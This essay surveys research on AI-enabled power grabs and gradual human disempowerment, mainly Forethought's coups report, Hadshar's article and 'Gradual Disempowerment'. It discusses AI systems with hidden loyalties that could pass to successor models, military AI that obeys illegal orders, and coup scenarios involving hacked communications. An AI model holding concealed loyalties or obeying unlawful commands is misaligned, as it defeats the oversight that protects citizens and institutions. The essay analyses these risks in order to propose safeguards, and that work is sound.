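A usurper would not have to automate the whole army. Ten soldiers carried out a successful coup in Ghana in 1981, and sixty did so in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who explains such cases as coordination games, in which plotters win if they can stop everyone else from organising against them. Most units stay in their barracks if they believe the matter is settled. A small automated force might be enough if the plotters also hacked military communications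 and told every unit that the fighting was over.

Surveillance is less prominent in the later research. Forethought treats it mainly as one use of cheap AI labour, which would let governments exercise legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tax inspectors can check 1% of returns and 30% of returns contain a punishable mistake. An opponent of the government then has a 0.3% risk of prosecution. With enough AI inspectors, the government could check every opponent's return and prosecute 30% of them for real offences, without passing a new law or faking evidence. Lie detection, the first technology listed in Dafoe's entry on totalitarianism, is not among Forethought's main risk factors.

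Dafoe pictured a state that used persuasion to break up opposition groups. Hadshar writes more broadly of "epistemic interference", the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. It can be deliberate, as when a company offers each member of Congress money and AI help with re-election, or happen because events move too fast to follow. Dafoe thought personal AI advisors might strengthen citizens, but Hadshar fears they will subtly favour the companies that built them. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the article, she says she found surprisingly little analysis of how any of this would work in practice.

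Kulveit and colleagues did the most to develop the argument about labour. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Such an economy serves human wishes fairly well without planning because it depends on people as workers and customers. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, so a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

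Oil states are the nearest comparison. In the interview, Hadshar put oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, in which case other rich democracies could survive automation. But if it stayed democratic because most of its revenue still comes from other sources, those democracies would be in danger once AI supplies nearly all of theirs. There are too few oil states to tell which explanation is right.

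Hadshar's article also develops the idea of a first mover who dominates everyone else. A country or company could "outgrow the world" by growing faster than the rest for long enough. If it began with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. But the conditions she lists are demanding, since the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading to others.

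### Whom would an AI workforce obey?

The early texts were mostly about what happens when machines cannot refuse an order. Forethought also asks whose orders the machines would put first if two authorities disagreed. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some of the robots will obey an illegal order, even though nobody planned a coup when they were built.

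In another scenario, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on an engineering system because the limits would slow the work. The system refuses illegal instructions but accepts unethical ones that no law yet forbids. AI could therefore become loyal to one person through ordinary decisions about speed and convenience.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while furthering someone else's interests. Forethought is especially worried about this because AI may soon do most of the work of building its successors, so a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually into military equipment.

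The evidence for hidden loyalties is limited. Researchers have shown that they can train models with concealed aims, but Forethought described those models in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should improve, but Forethought argues that auditors may still fail if a company denies them access or has far better AI than they do. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether one developer gets far ahead of everyone who could check its work.

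If an AI company gains a decisive strategic advantage, its own leaders might use it to seize power. Scott Alexander doubted that a chief executive would manage this, partly because the safety staff would be hard to replace with loyal and competent people. Forethought expects AI to replace such staff. A company that automates its research might give only a few executives access to its best systems, and they could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it made them more productive. The Oxford texts had allowed for a firm with such an advantage, but said much less about who inside the firm would control it.

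Researchers still disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is more likely to seize power. Davidson puts more weight than Hadshar on deliberate power grabs, while Hadshar gives a larger role to wealth and public confusion.

### Losing power without a usurper

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no malicious actor. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that let AI decide faster. Investors fund work that can expand by copying software, and young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. Firms then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

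The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles value erosion, the fourth risk on Dafoe's list, much more than robust totalitarianism. It also closely fits structural risk, since decent people with the same incentives would make the same choices. Their paper adds a detailed account of how trouble in the economy, culture or the state could spread to the others.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. In either case, much of the power could end up with AI systems rather than any human elite. Hadshar notes that the same forces might instead disempower most people and leave a few in control.

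*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long stall would certainly give institutions more time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a sudden jump in AI abilities, but their scenario does require AI to become a better substitute for people in almost every role.

### Safeguards against the people in charge

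Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI and proposes a rule against each:

| Route | What goes wrong | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys one leader even against the law | No one person controls enough systems for a coup |
| Hidden loyalties | Military AI serves someone outside the chain of command | Use AI from several independent developers |
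| Hacking | An attacker disables or takes over many systems at once | Use the best AI to secure vital systems before releasing it widely |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private army | Several government bodies oversee weapons research |

Under these proposals, developers also should train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. They should give outside auditors access to training data and the inner workings of models, and their security should work even against their most senior executives. These measures differ from the remedies in many general lists of AI risks, which are aimed at customers and thieves.

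Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, which would restore the check that Dafoe feared losing. The ban would need hardware or software that a ruler could not secretly alter.

Using several suppliers increases the chance that at least one sells compromised weapons. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14%, though the chance that all three do is only about 0.01%. A small force can win a coup, so one compromised supplier could be enough unless the other two suppliers' systems would stop the coup. And if all three used the same company's AI to design their weapons, a single hidden loyalty could affect all the weapons. This is why Forethought wants the developers to be independent as well as the manufacturers.

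A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. Forethought replies that contracts and shared controls are hard for one person to cancel, and that many usurpers are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. It also appeals to the veil of ignorance, as Bostrom and colleagues did, but that argument does little to restrain a front-runner who expects to win.

Forethought takes a firmer position on centralisation than the Oxford authors did. It advises against merging AI development into one national project unless necessary to reduce other risks. If there were only one project, no comparable project could audit it, and the army would depend on one supplier for everything.

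### The same people, but few citations

Many of the people involved had links to Oxford. In the opening footnote of the 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanked Hadshar "especially", along with Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and others. Seven years later, Hadshar co-wrote the coups report and wrote the 80,000 Hours article. In the coups report, Forethought also thanks Shulman and Karnofsky, along with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Helen Toner, whom Dafoe had thanked as well. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the report at Open Philanthropy, which had funded both Oxford groups. Cullen O'Keefe, who was first author on the Windfall Clause report, later wrote about AI that obeys the law, and Hadshar recommends that work as a promising way to prevent power grabs.

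*Gradual Disempowerment* has different authors, including David Krueger, who criticized the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Nora Ammann, who has discussed power concentration with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast.

The citations show much less continuity. The coups report's reference list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, his paper on openness, and *AGI and Lock-in*, but none of the four main Oxford texts, although the report repeats their arguments about soldiers, secure rulers and the veil of ignorance. The notes and reading list of Hadshar's article also include *AGI and Lock-in* but none of the four.

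Hadshar and the reviewers may have remembered these ideas from conversations in 2018. The ideas may also have come from the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Forethought cites and which resembles Dafoe's entry on totalitarianism. Or the later researchers may have worked them out independently from the scholarship on coups. Political scientists did eventually take part, as Dafoe had wanted. Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi, who have both published research on coups, commented on the report.

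*AGI and Lock-in* has the clearest direct influence on the coups report, which cites it and which Finnveden also worked on. It is plausible but unproven that Dafoe's mechanisms influenced the report too. His footnote thanks Hadshar among others for comments, conversations and related work, but this does not show that she discussed the passage on repression. In a forum post, Hadshar wrote that people had not been thinking seriously about extreme power concentration for very long. She named the coups report, *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, which is about governments that come to depend on AI revenue, as the best work so far. Newcomers were unlikely to treat Dafoe's agenda as the start of this literature, since even Hadshar, who had a link to it, did not.

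### A field of a few dozen people

The "few dozen people" in Hadshar's estimate worked at a handful of organisations. A 2026 estimate is that perhaps a dozen people work on the risk full time. Neither figure comes from a systematic count. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants for the subject, worth $4 million, though private donors had more money available.

A grantmaker at Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) commented on the forum post that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027, but expected the first fifty to find it difficult because so much about the problem was still unclear.

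### Objections and replies

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that power may stay dispersed because armies adopt technology slowly, governments would redistribute the new wealth, and citizens would never give up the vote. Hadshar replied that wartime pressure can speed things up enormously, as it did for the atomic bomb. An army with little practice at vetting AI might then buy it in a rush. She expects some redistribution, but points out that rich countries give very little to poor ones, and that people living on handouts cannot strike.

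Hadshar expects Americans to keep the vote. She imagines parties using biased AI to help choose candidates, and candidates competing to offer the biggest handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Elections could plausibly lose their importance this way, but the scenario assumes that no rival company or party would have any interest in exposing the bias.

How concentrated power becomes depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer gets. One commenter suggested that AI would remove the coordination costs that limit the size of organisations, so a single system could run everything. Hadshar doubted this, because a workforce of identical copies would make the same mistakes and perhaps invent less. She also argued that economies of scale would concentrate power only if one actor's AI was much better than everybody else's. In her article, she accepts that AI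 research may not speed itself up much, in which case rivals could keep up and power would be more likely to stay spread out.

Other critics repeat the argument that concentrated power could reduce racing and keep dangerous abilities from terrorists. Hadshar answers that regulation and international agreements could also reduce those risks, and that a struggle to become the sole developer would make everyone more reckless in the meantime. Some safeguards help against both power grabs and misaligned AI, since an audit can reveal hidden aims whether a person or an AI put them there. Hadshar's reply is good on misaligned AI but weaker on engineered viruses, where sharing abilities widely could still do harm.

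An optimistic commenter argued that most people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth, so even a small elite that controlled whole galaxies would be generous. In the article, Hadshar grants that people might live very well under such an elite, but they would have no political voice, which epsilon-magnanimity also leaves out.

Campaigning against power grabs could also backfire by inspiring ambitious people to attempt one, or by starting a race to seize power before somebody else does. For this reason, Hadshar advises most readers to keep the risk of power grabs in mind but not work on it directly. She recommends less provocative language and prefers audits and transparency to detailed accounts of how a takeover would work. She also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to take power themselves, a problem that careful wording doesn't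 solve. Forethought's proposal to share information with legislators from every major party addresses it better.

Another commenter complained that the article left out the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power could become dangerously concentrated before superintelligence arrives, so a ban might have to cover artificial general intelligence and begin fairly soon. Such a ban would be harder to achieve, but that is not a reason to leave it off the list of remedies. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because a body able to stop every developer in the world would itself hold a great deal of power.
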